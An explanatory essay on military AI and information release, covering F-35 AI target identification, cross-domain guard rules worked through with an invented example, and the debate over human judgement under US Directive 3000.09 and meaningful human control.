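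A signal can be ambiguous even with a good library. An unfamiliar transmission may come from a new weapon or from a well-known radar in a different mode, and countries on opposite sides sometimes buy the same radar. Testing has also been a weak point. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported in its fiscal year 2020 review that the American laboratory lacked the equipment to test the files fully under realistic conditions. The F-35 programme had also cut funding for flight tests of new files. The laboratory may have improved since then.

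### Software that suggests an identification

In February 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a Project Overwatch test flight from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, in which a machine-learning model resolved ambiguities among emitters, the sources of radar and radio signals. The company said it was the first time a tactical AI model had generated an "independent Combat ID" on a pilot's display in flight. After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and loaded the new version for the next flight.

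The trial shows that the model can run on the aircraft and that engineers can update it quickly. It is much weaker evidence that the identifications are accurate, because Lockheed Martin did not publish error rates or say how many emitters the model was tested on. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026) reports that the company paid for the work itself, without a specific Air Force contract, and seemed to be pitching it as an upgrade.

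The Jerusalem Post reported that the pilot would still review the output and be entirely responsible for the final decision. But the pilot would have difficulty checking that output independently, because the F-35 is meant to fight at distances far beyond eyesight and its pilots already depend on software to turn sensor readings into icons. Output from another program could help if it differs from the first and the pilot has time to find out why. If the two match, both may still contain an error from the same signal.

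Faster retraining also affects the engineers. Under the existing process, somebody decides whether a new signal belongs in the library. Lockheed Martin did not say who, if anyone, checks its automated tool's labels before the next flight. A wrong label could reach the cockpit the same day, whereas more people have a chance to notice it under the slower process.

### Onto the data link

The F-35 has now labelled the friendly aircraft hostile, and it shares the track over one of two main links. The Multifunction Advanced Data Link (MADL) is hard to jam and carries a lot of detail, including how uncertain the measured position is and which features led to the identification. Very few other types of aircraft can use it, however. The other link, Link 16, is an older network that many allied ships and aircraft have.

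Network planners decide before an operation who may join a link and what each participant transmits. Officers decide which criteria justify each label. Link 16 offers a short list of identities, including unknown, friend, neutral, suspect and hostile, so the crew of a ship that receives the track sees "hostile" and may not see the 87% figure on which it was based. The receiving software also affects how a message is interpreted. Greg Lemons, a mission systems expert at Lockheed Martin, told Aviation Today that the Link 16 standard leaves a lot of leeway. A sender can believe it has passed on good information when the other platform's software has misinterpreted it. Track numbers can also cause confusion, as a reused one probably did aboard the American cruiser Vincennes before she shot down an airliner in 1988.

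The destroyer receives the track directly if it is on the same Link 16 network as the F-35. If instead the F-35 and the frigate share a secret national network and the ally is on a separate coalition network, the track must pass through a cross-domain guard.

### What a guard does

A cross-domain guard connects networks that differ in classification or releasability. Classification is the level of secrecy, such as Secret. Releasability is the marking that shows which states or organisations may receive the information. For example, two networks can both be Secret while only one is open to an ally.

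*A Survey of Cross Domain Solutions for Distributed Mission Training*, by Ross, Oliver and Ryan, defines a rule set as a table of instructions that determines which data may cross between security domains and how the guard device handles them. The survey describes a British system whose rules can block a message, overwrite some of its fields, allow it if it meets certain conditions, or limit the rate at which data cross. Such guards are common. The US Navy's Radiant Mercury dates from the mid-1990s and had more than 800 installations by 2018. In a 2003 naval exercise, it connected a secret network open only to Americans with one also open to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

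The frigate's guard might have the following invented rules. It applies them in order.

| Rule | Action | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Message is not a track report or a track correction | Block | The two navies, in their exchange agreement |
| 2. Releasability marking does not include the ally | Block | National officials who own the data |
| 3. Message names the sensor or gives its confidence | Delete those fields, continue | Officials who protect the sensor |
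| 4. Position is more precise than 500 m | Round to 500 m, continue | The same officials |
| 5. Message contains free text | Hold for a human reviewer | The official who approved the guard |
| 6. No rule has stopped the message | Pass | The same official |

Three messages arrive within a few minutes. The first is about track 417, the friendly aircraft that the F-35 has labelled hostile. The second is about track 418, a real missile that a secret sensor has detected heading for the destroyer. The third corrects the first, because the aircraft's pilot has got through on the radio.

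| | Track 417 | Track 418 | Correction to 417 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Hostile | Hostile | Friend |
| Type of message | Track report, continue | Track report, continue | Correction, continue |
| Marking | Includes the ally, continue | National only, **block** | Includes the ally, continue |
| Sensor and confidence | "F-35 receiver, 87%", delete | Not reached | None |
| Position | To 50 m, round | Not reached | To 50 m, round |
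| Free text | None | Not reached | "Pilot confirms transponder failed", **hold** |
| Result | Passes, altered | Blocked | Waits for a reviewer |

The guard has followed every rule correctly. However, the destroyer has a track that labels a friendly aircraft as hostile, has received no warning of the missile, and will not get the correction until a reviewer reads four words. If the review takes ten minutes, an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second will travel 120 km in that time. The guard has also deleted the 87% figure and the name of the sensor, details that might have made the destroyer's officers more cautious.

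Better rules would help. The guard could delete free text from a correction and pass the rest at once, or send a bare warning of an incoming missile with the position rounded and the source of the warning left out. But someone has to anticipate these cases, and officials whose job is to protect a sensor may not be the people most concerned with how quickly a destroyer can react.

### How people write and test the rules

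Live rule sets are secret, so one of the best public descriptions comes from a training network. McElveen, Liedy and colleagues (2010) explained in *Cross Domain Rule Set Verification Tools and Process Improvements* how developers prepared a guard between American flight simulators operating at different levels of secrecy.

A working group first collects the security classification guides, which list what people must protect. For each secret, the group asks what in the data could reveal it. In one of the paper's made-up examples, the secret is how long an aircraft can stay in the air. Anyone who sees the aircraft take off and land can work out the flight time, so the group blocks the messages that reveal take-off and landing as well as the fuel data. Instructors could still defeat this protection by refuelling the simulated aircraft, so another rule blocks resupply messages. Some protections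 are instructions to people, such as what pilots must not say on the radio.

The group writes the rules in plain English, circulates them to the owners of the data and the users on both sides, and meets until everyone agrees. Engineers then turn the rules into code. A rule might make the guard block every message that reports a shot, or replace the name of the aircraft that fired with another name. The simulator's maker must certify how the simulator represents those aircraft, because otherwise the guard could alter the wrong field.

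Engineers test the guard in four phases. They first check it with an unclassified rule set, then load the real rules and feed it prepared messages whose correct results they know. Next they test it over the actual network, with one secret site standing in for the less secret one. A site that really operates at the lower level takes part only after several successful runs. Software counts the messages on both sides of the guard. If nine reports of shots enter and the rules should block five, four should come out.

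Testers also put displays from the two sides next to each other, because correct counts do not show whether the remaining picture makes sense. McElveen and colleagues found that this comparison could reveal unexpected consequences of the rules. Ross and colleagues warn that in training, altered data can look consistent and still lead people to respond in a way that would be wrong in the real situation. The same could presumably happen at sea, where the consequences would be worse.

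Testers also confirm that a broken guard lets nothing through. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but unless the link reports the fault, the destroyer's officers may think the lack of data means the sky is empty.

A separate official approves the guard for use. In *Should the U.S. Navy Adopt a True Multi-Level Security Environment?*, Mannix (2020), a naval officer, described a longer approval process for operational American networks. A technical board reviews the documents at each step and advises a second board, which must approve the project at several points. An authorizing official must also agree before the final decision, which a risk committee makes or delegates. Mannix thought these layers could slow the adoption of guards.

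Human reviewers are still needed when a message's meaning depends on more than its fields. A guard can search a document for forbidden words but may miss a secret described in other words. Mannix also describes aggregation, where many unclassified pieces together reveal something secret and a person may need to judge the whole. On the training network, experts listened to the pilots' radio conversations because no rule could reliably check them.

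### A default that sent data home

The F-35's Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) handles maintenance, spare parts and mission planning. FlightGlobal's *Lockheed to build ALIS data transfer controls for F-35* reports that partner countries worried the system would automatically send information to Lockheed Martin's hub in Fort Worth, Texas, which could let the company and the United States learn when and where foreign jets were flying. Israel Defense's *Norway: F-35 Jet Sent Sensitive Data to Lockheed Martin* reports that the Norwegian air force found one of its jets sending sensitive data to the company's servers.

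Australia had reviewed the system's data security in 2013, but the Pentagon did not list the matter as a serious deficiency until December 2016. Some countries wrote temporary software patches in the meantime. According to internal Pentagon documents quoted in Defense News' *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't* (2019), two or more countries had threatened to leave the programme or stop sending data. Vice Admiral Mat Winter, who ran the programme, said that nobody had ever told him this. The worry about data security is well documented, but the documents do not name the countries, so it is hard to tell how serious the threat was.

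In August 2018 Lockheed Martin received a $26 million contract to build a filter with which each country could review and block outgoing messages. The War Zone's *Foreign F-35 Users Spend Millions to Stop Jet's Computer From Sharing* reported that the international partners supplied all the money. By June 2019, Winter said, Norway, Israel, the United Kingdom and Italy had the filter. A later version was meant to separate the releasable parts of every message from the non-releasable parts. The Register (2016) had already asked whether partners would be able to inspect the filter's source code. The partners had some reason to ask, because Lockheed Martin wrote the filter and was also the company whose access they wanted to limit.

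A country that blocks all data may have to carry out extra inspections and may wait longer for spares, because Lockheed Martin and the programme office use the data to judge when an aircraft needs maintenance and to supply parts. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* describes a newer system, the Operational Data Integrated Network, that is replacing ALIS. Partner countries will need to check the new system's defaults as well.

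### Too many messages to read

Having a person read each message before release, as a safeguard, would require a large staff at a busy headquarters. If a headquarters handled 50,000 messages a day and a reviewer needed 30 seconds for each, the reading would take about 417 hours a day, or 52 eight-hour shifts without breaks. Even with that many reviewers, a burst of messages during an attack would create a queue.

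If instead nobody reviews the messages and the rules wrongly release 0.1% of them, there are 50 wrong releases a day. If the rules wrongly block another 0.1%, 50 needed messages a day never arrive, and the intended recipients do not know to ask for them.

Most organisations would look for something in between. If the guard holds only the most doubtful 2%, a reviewer has 1,000 messages to check, which takes about eight hours and 20 minutes. Assume that 40 of the 50 wrong releases are among those messages and that the reviewer catches nine in ten. That stops 36 wrong releases and lets 14 through. This is a large improvement for one person's working day, but it depends on the guard holding the right messages. If the mistakes mostly look routine, the guard will release most of them and the reviewer will spend the day checking messages that were safe to send.

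The totals also count a wrongly released lunch menu the same as a wrongly released submarine position, though only the second might do harm. Tracks also go out of date quickly. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers 9 km during a 30-second review. Review therefore suits documents and imagery much better than air defence, where the only practical choice may be whether to trust the rule.

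### ACME and the classification guides

The Pentagon wants to automate part of the work that comes before any guard. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memo that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued on 5 October 2026. The memo orders a small-scale deployment of an "automated security classification capability" within six months. The pilot will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force, whose top civilian official will run it for the whole department.

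ACME concerns the role of the original classification authority, a designated official who first decides that a kind of information is secret and how secret it is. Other staff apply that decision to the documents they write, and it reaches the rules of guards through classification guides. According to the memo, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all these original decisions if the pilot succeeds. The wording leaves unclear whether ACME would be an organised record of what officials have decided or would draft decisions for them to approve, much as they might approve a target that software recommends. The Pentagon did not immediately tell reporters which AI models it would use.

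The case for a change is strong. In an August request to industry, officials said that hundreds of people with this authority use outdated tools, make many errors and often classify too much. The department also has a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security thought automation could reduce mislabelling and help information reach allies. He added that the vast majority of information probably isn't sensitive enough for misclassification to be a worry.

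But he also warned that misclassification could happen faster and on a larger scale. A wrong entry in a single department-wide reference could reach every guide and guard that relies on it, and all of them would repeat the error until somebody corrected it, whereas an official who misjudges a document creates only one problem. Allies may then receive the information sooner, and an enemy who cannot break into an American network might get it from a less secure allied one.

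Wallin was also concerned about the combined effect of many small releases. Each track the frigate sends is harmless on its own and passes the guard, but anyone who collects a month of them can plot where tracks first appear, and so estimate how far its radar reaches and in which directions it is weak. A guard or human reviewer that checks messages one at a time will miss this. Faster declassification would give an enemy more pieces to combine, although software that kept a record of everything released might also be better than people at detecting the pattern. Nobody has yet published results from ACME that would show whether it can.

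### When another ship acts on the track

Blocking information can endanger the people who need it. A shared track of a missile still beyond a destroyer's radar horizon, for example, can give the crew several more minutes to respond. Officials who write release rules can still easily treat blocking as the safe choice, because a leak can cause a scandal and an undelivered message usually does not.

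Missing information can also cause a crew to fire on friendly forces. After a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado in 2003, British investigators found that the battery lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew did not have the wider picture of the airspace. A guard that blocks too much could leave a crew in a similar position, though no guard withheld information in that case. *Cross-Domain Solutions 101*, a guide from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, calls the lack of information sharing a key reason behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. That simplifies a complicated failure, but it explains why American officials have pressed for more sharing ever since.

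Track 417 poses the opposite danger. Frey told Aviation Today that, in tests, aircraft had successfully fired missiles using only target data shared by others. The destroyer could therefore fire at an aircraft that its own sensors have never detected. If an officer must approve the shot, they can call the frigate and ask how its crew identified the aircraft. But if the destroyer's own doctrine statements accept a "hostile" label from the link as grounds to fire, the frigate's information release triggers the destroyer's weapon release, and no person on either ship has considered this particular aircraft. Lawyers would still have to settle which state is liable.

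The destroyer's officers can make hitting the friendly aircraft less likely by requiring the ship's own sensors to confirm a label before any automatic shot. However, the automatic system then couldn't fire at an incoming missile until the missile came over the ship's horizon.

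## The view that judgement exercised in advance is enough

Suppose the destroyer fires at the friendly aircraft under one of its doctrine statements. Many officers and officials would still call this a human decision, though a bad one, because the captain approved the rule, knew roughly where and when it would apply, and accepted that it might sometimes be wrong. On this view, people exercise judgement over force when they choose the weapon, the area, the time and the type of target, and they don't have to approve each shot as well.

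Horowitz (2025) sets out this view at length in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He is a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the American directive on autonomy in weapons in 2023. He complains that officials keep citing a requirement for a human in the loop, which the directive does not contain. He says its drafters left those words out on purpose.

### Force that nobody can call back

An artillery battery that fires at a crossroads 20 km away can't recall its shells. They take roughly a minute to arrive, and a bus may reach the crossroads in that time. The officer who gave the order had to judge beforehand how likely that was, and remains responsible for the order. Armies have long worked this way and regarded the decision as the officer's.

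Horowitz extends the reasoning to a future air-to-air missile. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then switches on its seeker, looks for a target with image-recognition software and steers into whatever it has identified. Nobody can overrule it after launch. He sees the same human decisions as with the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile already in service, and says the only difference is a smarter seeker. For the Phalanx gun, the human decisions he counts are the commander's permission to use it and the operator's choice to switch it to automatic.

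He admits that other cases are harder. A later generation of uncrewed aircraft might fly out with orders to attack enemy bombers and fire without asking again. He would accept this if the software had passed its tests, and would hold the commander who approved the mission accountable. He is much more doubtful about an autonomous tank, which could meet such varied targets and situations that it would probably need closer oversight and narrower missions. As a rule of thumb, he thinks the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to use such weapons without weakening accountability. He also finds it easier to imagine software being approved to recognise ships than to decide whether a person is a combatant.

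So even for Horowitz, judgement in advance is enough only where people can predict fairly well what the weapon will encounter, as they could with the CAPTOR mine in deep water.

The comparison with older weapons leaves out a difference in who picks the target. A pilot usually fires an AIM-120 at a particular aircraft on the radar, whereas Horowitz's missile may find a target that no person has picked. Under the directive's definitions, that difference can make a weapon autonomous rather than semi-autonomous. It also changes what has to be predicted. An artillery officer predicts what will be at one crossroads a minute later, while the commander of a searching weapon has to predict what its software will mistake for a target, across a whole area, for as long as the search lasts. Holders of the view can reasonably answer that a shell hits whatever is at the crossroads, while a good seeker might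 spare a bus. But that depends on how good the seeker is, so the argument from custom also needs test results to support it.

Horowitz wants people to stop using the word "loop", because it implies continuous supervision that ordinary missiles never had. He gives a similar reason for the American government's long opposition to "meaningful human control". Many existing guided weapons would fail that standard if people took it to mean close supervision, and unguided bombs would fall even further short.

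Some allies use wording close to that of the United States. The Cove, a professional site for the Australian Army, quotes NATO's principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and a British policy of "appropriate human oversight". Wider British doctrine uses the phrase "meaningful human control", but says this is achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement", wording that an American official could probably accept. Türkiye's statement to the GGE about mission parameters that a human had already authorized relies on the same idea. Governments that think existing law is sufficient generally need some version of it too.

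Nuclear weapons are the exception. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear use. Horowitz gives a good reason for this, which is the weapons' unique destructive power. The United States has therefore accepted a fixed minimum of human involvement in one case, and the dispute is over which other cases deserve one.

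### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American directive turns this view into a procedure. The Department of Defense requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon to undergo realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts to it, and testers must look for unanticipated behaviour. Developers test again after software changes to check that the safety features still work. The services must also train operators and certify that they can exercise judgement over the weapon, and lawyers must review the weapon.

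Some autonomous weapons need two further approvals from senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the plans. They check, among other things, that the weapon can stay within the commander's limits on time and area, and that its method of choosing targets accounts for risks to everything else nearby. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The developers must show the three officials that crews understand the controls, that the weapon performs under realistic conditions, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended.

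Here is how the rules apply to some of the weapons in the earlier examples.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finishes its dive on a vehicle the pilot marked | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Frigate's gun in automatic mode against a burst of missiles | No | Supervised defence of a crewed ship against objects |
| The same gun on an uncrewed vessel, under remote supervision | No | Supervised defence of a deployed uncrewed vessel against objects |
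| The same gun set to fire automatically at people in boats | Yes, twice | The exemption covers materiel targets only |
| Drones that search an area for any tank of one model | Yes, twice | They choose from a type of target |
| The same drones after approval, now also hunting trucks | Yes, twice more, if this goes beyond the earlier approval | Different target set |

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", and the directive puts no time limit on a waiver. Officers would most want to skip the reviews during a war, when they could also most easily claim urgent need.

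Horowitz calls the reviews a simple checklist of requirements that any weapon should meet anyway. He stresses that the directive bans no type of weapon and does not restrict research, prototypes or experiments. He wants to reassure officers who avoid autonomy because they fear the paperwork. A critic could cite the same points as evidence that the reviews add little beyond the attention of three busy officials. That attention may still be useful, since an official who must personally approve a weapon has a reason to ask difficult questions.

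Outsiders can't tell whether the officials ask them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who would not discuss the process for any particular weapon, so outsiders don't know how many weapons the reviewers have refused, if any.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. Its auditors questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches people about these guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized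 posts. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a memo, which is softer guidance than the directive. Still, the directive relies on monitoring after a weapon enters service, so the three answers about monitoring are not encouraging.

The reviews largely leave out information release. CSIS argues for treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system, including the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. Reviewers might then have to examine the F-35's fusion software as well as the missile that uses its labels. That would take far more work, but it would cover the step at which track 417 was labelled hostile.

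The Department of Defense issued the first version of *DoDD 3000.09* in November 2012 and made a minor amendment in 2017. The Arms Control Association credits the directive with breaking new ground at a time when few rules existed. The 2012 version already contained the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The definition that the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time referred to intervention by "a human operator", while the 2023 text has only "an operator". The change probably makes no difference, because the newer glossary defines an operator as a person.

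Garamone (2023) says in the Pentagon's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core of the directive stayed the same, and cites advances in technology, changes in the department's structure and a different security environment as reasons for the revision. Horowitz told reporters it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The revision created a working group to support the senior reviewers and extended the exemption for defensive systems, which had covered crewed ships and bases, to uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It also tied weapons that use AI to the department's ethical principles for AI. The revision was partly meant to correct misunderstandings. Horowitz recalls that campaigners seemed to imagine a stockpile of killer robots in the basement, while many people inside the Pentagon believed such weapons were forbidden.

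### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, instead of the ten-year interval that had applied to Pentagon directives. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Horowitz's missile, which nobody can overrule after launch, fits that definition badly. Whoever rewrites the directive will have to decide whether controls applied before launch are enough to make a weapon controllable.

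The 90 days ended on 3 September. In late July Just Security still described the update as pending, and in early December there appeared to be no public report of a new version. The 2023 text therefore seems to be still in force. The lack of a report is weak evidence, though, because the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and the revision became public only in June.

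In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned that weaker testing could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an accident so that the host country would close its bases to American forces. He asked for answers within two weeks. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported a week after the letter that he had heard nothing.

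A defense official told NOTUS that the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive contains no such statement. If Pentagon officials describe the policy this way a year after Horowitz's article, the public can hardly know what it is.

The targeting doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to attack. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, its new chapter on the future says the speed of war and enemies' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and says that relying on it exclusively raises moral and legal dilemmas that need "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which it does not supply. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tool they use.

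That last sentence fits the view that judgement in advance is enough, but the idea of AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring" fits it less well. A commander who loads a doctrine statement has at least chosen the conditions for firing, while one who monitors a machine that acts by itself may have chosen only to switch it on. The chapter describes a possible future rather than a requirement, so the outcome depends heavily on who writes the missing guidelines.

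Some of that work may go to a new organisation. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027. Such a command needs authorization from Congress, but the memo says that without new legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The headline of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that support in Congress is uncertain.

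A similar command proposed in a Senate bill would handle joint training and doctrine as well as preparing forces. If human judgement belongs mostly in the preparation, the people who write the training and doctrine do much of the judging. The mission statement that Vincent quotes is about integrating forces with industry, building cheap unmanned systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", with no mention of judgement.

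### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

Some people instead defend delegation because they expect machines to harm fewer people who should not be harmed. They care more about this than about who makes the decision.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made this case in the late 2000s. A frightened soldier may shoot first at an approaching car, but a robot has no life to protect and can wait. It does not get tired or take revenge for a dead friend, and it may combine information from more sensors than a person could follow. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the law of war and the robot's orders, and block any that broke them. He claimed only that robots might eventually behave better than soldiers, and he later supported a moratorium until there was evidence that they would.

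How much this would help depends on what causes the harm. A machine that cannot feel anger would prevent massacres committed in anger, but it would not have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, who shot down friendly aircraft while relying on a wrong classification. The governor, like the flight monitors on uncrewed aircraft, also depends on what the sensors recognise.

A more modest version of this view keeps a person in the decision and gives them more time to make it. The Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), by the lawyer Davit Khachatryan, considers the uncrewed wingmen that the US Air Force is developing, such as Anduril's Fury. These aircraft would fly ahead of a crewed fighter, provoke enemy radars into switching on and draw the first missiles. A pilot who isn't dodging a missile can check whether civilians are near the target and call off the attack if something looks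 wrong. Khachatryan adds that attackers must by law act on the information reasonably available to them, so a pilot with a clearer picture would have fewer excuses for a mistake.

The extra seconds that a machine wingman gives a pilot are a good argument for letting machines fly and scout, but not much of one for letting them select targets, because all the benefit comes from what the pilot does with that time. People who cite the argument in support of fully autonomous weapons are applying it to a different question. Khachatryan also expects pilots to trust a wingman too much after it has been right a few times, and expects enemies to feed it false signals.

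He asks for realistic trials with jamming, decoys, poor satellite navigation and civilians present. Pilots must show in these trials that they can verify targets, recognise when they are in doubt, and abort. He also wants tamper-evident records of the software version, what the pilot saw, when warnings appeared and when anyone overrode the machine. He cites research that links awareness of the situation with better identification, but no results from trials of the wingmen.

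Trials of weapons that select their own targets would have to be large. Suppose that crews with the same sensors pick a wrong target once in 100 engagements. A machine with the same error rate would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 engagements without a mistake, so testers need roughly 300 in a row to be fairly confident that it does better. If it makes one mistake, they need about 475 in total. If the crews err only once in 1,000 engagements, testers need about 3,000 without a mistake. Nobody will fire that many missiles in a trial, so most of the evidence will come from simulation, and will be only as good as the simulation's model of towns and the people in them. Testers may also have to repeat the work after a software update.

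Real use also provides some evidence. Horowitz writes that the Phalanx has operated safely for decades, including recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. "Safely" overstates its record, since a Phalanx killed an officer on the Iwo Jima in 1989, but the record is probably still good enough to justify using the gun against missiles. Hardly anything else looks like the target in that role, however, so the record is almost no evidence of how safely an autonomous weapon would find and attack trucks near a town.

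A lower error rate could still mean more victims if the number of attacks rises. Crews that get 4% of 100 attacks wrong hit four wrong targets, while a machine that gets 2% of 500 attacks wrong hits ten. Under the new targeting doctrine, AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations", so this is a practical concern. A supporter could reply that the extra attacks might end a war sooner. That may be true, but it is a much bigger claim than that machines make fewer mistakes.

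### Is "appropriate" a standard?

The main objection to the American policy is that "appropriate" sets no minimum level of human judgement. Suppose a commander sends drones to search a province for a week and destroy every truck of a certain model. The directive's limits on time and area don't settle whether this involves enough judgement, because the commander intended the search to last a week and cover a province. The senior reviewers might well refuse such a weapon, but they would do so because they thought it unwise, since it doesn't clearly break any numerical limit or condition in the directive.

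Defenders reply that any fixed minimum would forbid weapons that save lives. If a person had to approve every shot, the frigate's crew might not have time to stop several fast missiles and might die. A minimum that suits an autonomous tank would make no sense for an anti-missile gun. Horowitz told NOTUS that his office wrote the current text so that it could adapt to new technology, which a list of fixed conditions would do badly.

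This argument works against a single rule for all weapons, but not against different minimums for different uses. The directive already distinguishes between uses by exempting supervised defence. A government could let ships like the frigate defend themselves automatically and still require a person to approve each target when drones search for trucks near a town.

A government would lose the ability to attack when its communications are jammed. Horowitz expects American forces in the western Pacific to fight without reliable communications, and a drone that needs permission to attack is useless if it cannot reach its operators. That is a real military disadvantage, and a better reason to resist a minimum than the case of a ship under attack. But this argument is harder to win support for, because the drone is attacking and the lives at risk may include those of bystanders.

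The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to add detail to the standard in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June 2026. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that systems must allow supervision, let people intervene or stop them, have fail-safes for manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, create a database of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected. The Pentagon asked to cut that office's budget by two thirds in the same year.

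NOTUS fairly objects that the draft never details what human judgement would look like. The draft lists features that the machine must have, but not what the person must know or consider. It does set a minimum of sorts by requiring a means of stopping the weapon. Read strictly, that requirement would rule out Horowitz's missile, and perhaps any drone that carries on after losing its link, unless the final law exempted them. The House version mostly tells the Pentagon to consider such matters when it updates the directive. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could usefully put the human role in decisions about force into law, so some supporters of judgement in advance would accept legislation if it didn't specify when the judgement must be made.

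By mid-November neither bill was law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, while the Senate failed that month to open debate on its version. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and the proposed robotics command was among the unresolved points. If Congress passes nothing by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and it must start again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind most of the Senate language, is in line to chair the committee.

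## The view that delegation needs binding limits or a ban

The Senate's draft would bind only the United States, and most of it concerns features that a weapon must have. People who want international limits think this focus misses the main problem, which is how much anyone knows about the place where the weapon will strike. For example, an officer with a stop button still needs a way to see that a bus has driven up beside the target.

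Many of them also believe it is wrong to let a machine kill someone because sensor readings match a description, even an accurate one. The two concerns can lead to different rules. Someone who cares only about control might accept a weapon that finds and attacks soldiers if it recognised them reliably and its users understood it well, but someone who objects to killing by description would reject that weapon no matter how much it was improved.

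### What makes control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a small British group called Article 36. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to the group's 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control, which could be true of a weapon that somebody merely switches on. Article 36 asked for meaningful control over each attack, and by 2014 the phrase was a central theme of the CCW talks.

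In 2015, Horowitz and Scharre illustrated the problem with a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. That person is in the loop and approves every shot, but controls very little.

Experts disagreed about what else control requires, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) describe two of their answers in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell and the philosopher Peter Asaro wanted a person to decide on each attack shortly before it begins, while the scholar Roorda thought proper planning under NATO's targeting procedures could be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that anyone could assess such answers without a theory of control, and they built one from the philosophy of free will.

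The argument starts from the view of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may see a good reason to go out and help an injured person in the street, but be unable to do so because of the phobia. We excuse them because the process does not respond to that reason. By contrast, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because they chose that method.

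Applied to weapons, this gives two conditions. The first, called tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test is what the system would have done if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error. It was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, much as a tank detector might rely on mud, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon could likewise have a perfect record in trials and still fail this condition.

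Under the second condition, called tracing, at least one person who designs, deploys or operates the system must be able to understand what it can do, what its use may cause, and that others may fairly hold them to account. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. The driver is too drunk to be in control when they crash, but we trace responsibility back to their decision to drink before driving. An officer who cannot stop a weapon in its last seconds may similarly be responsible because of a choice made hours earlier. Although officers rely on engineers and inspectors, they have a duty to check whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. Its designers have a duty to make that check possible.

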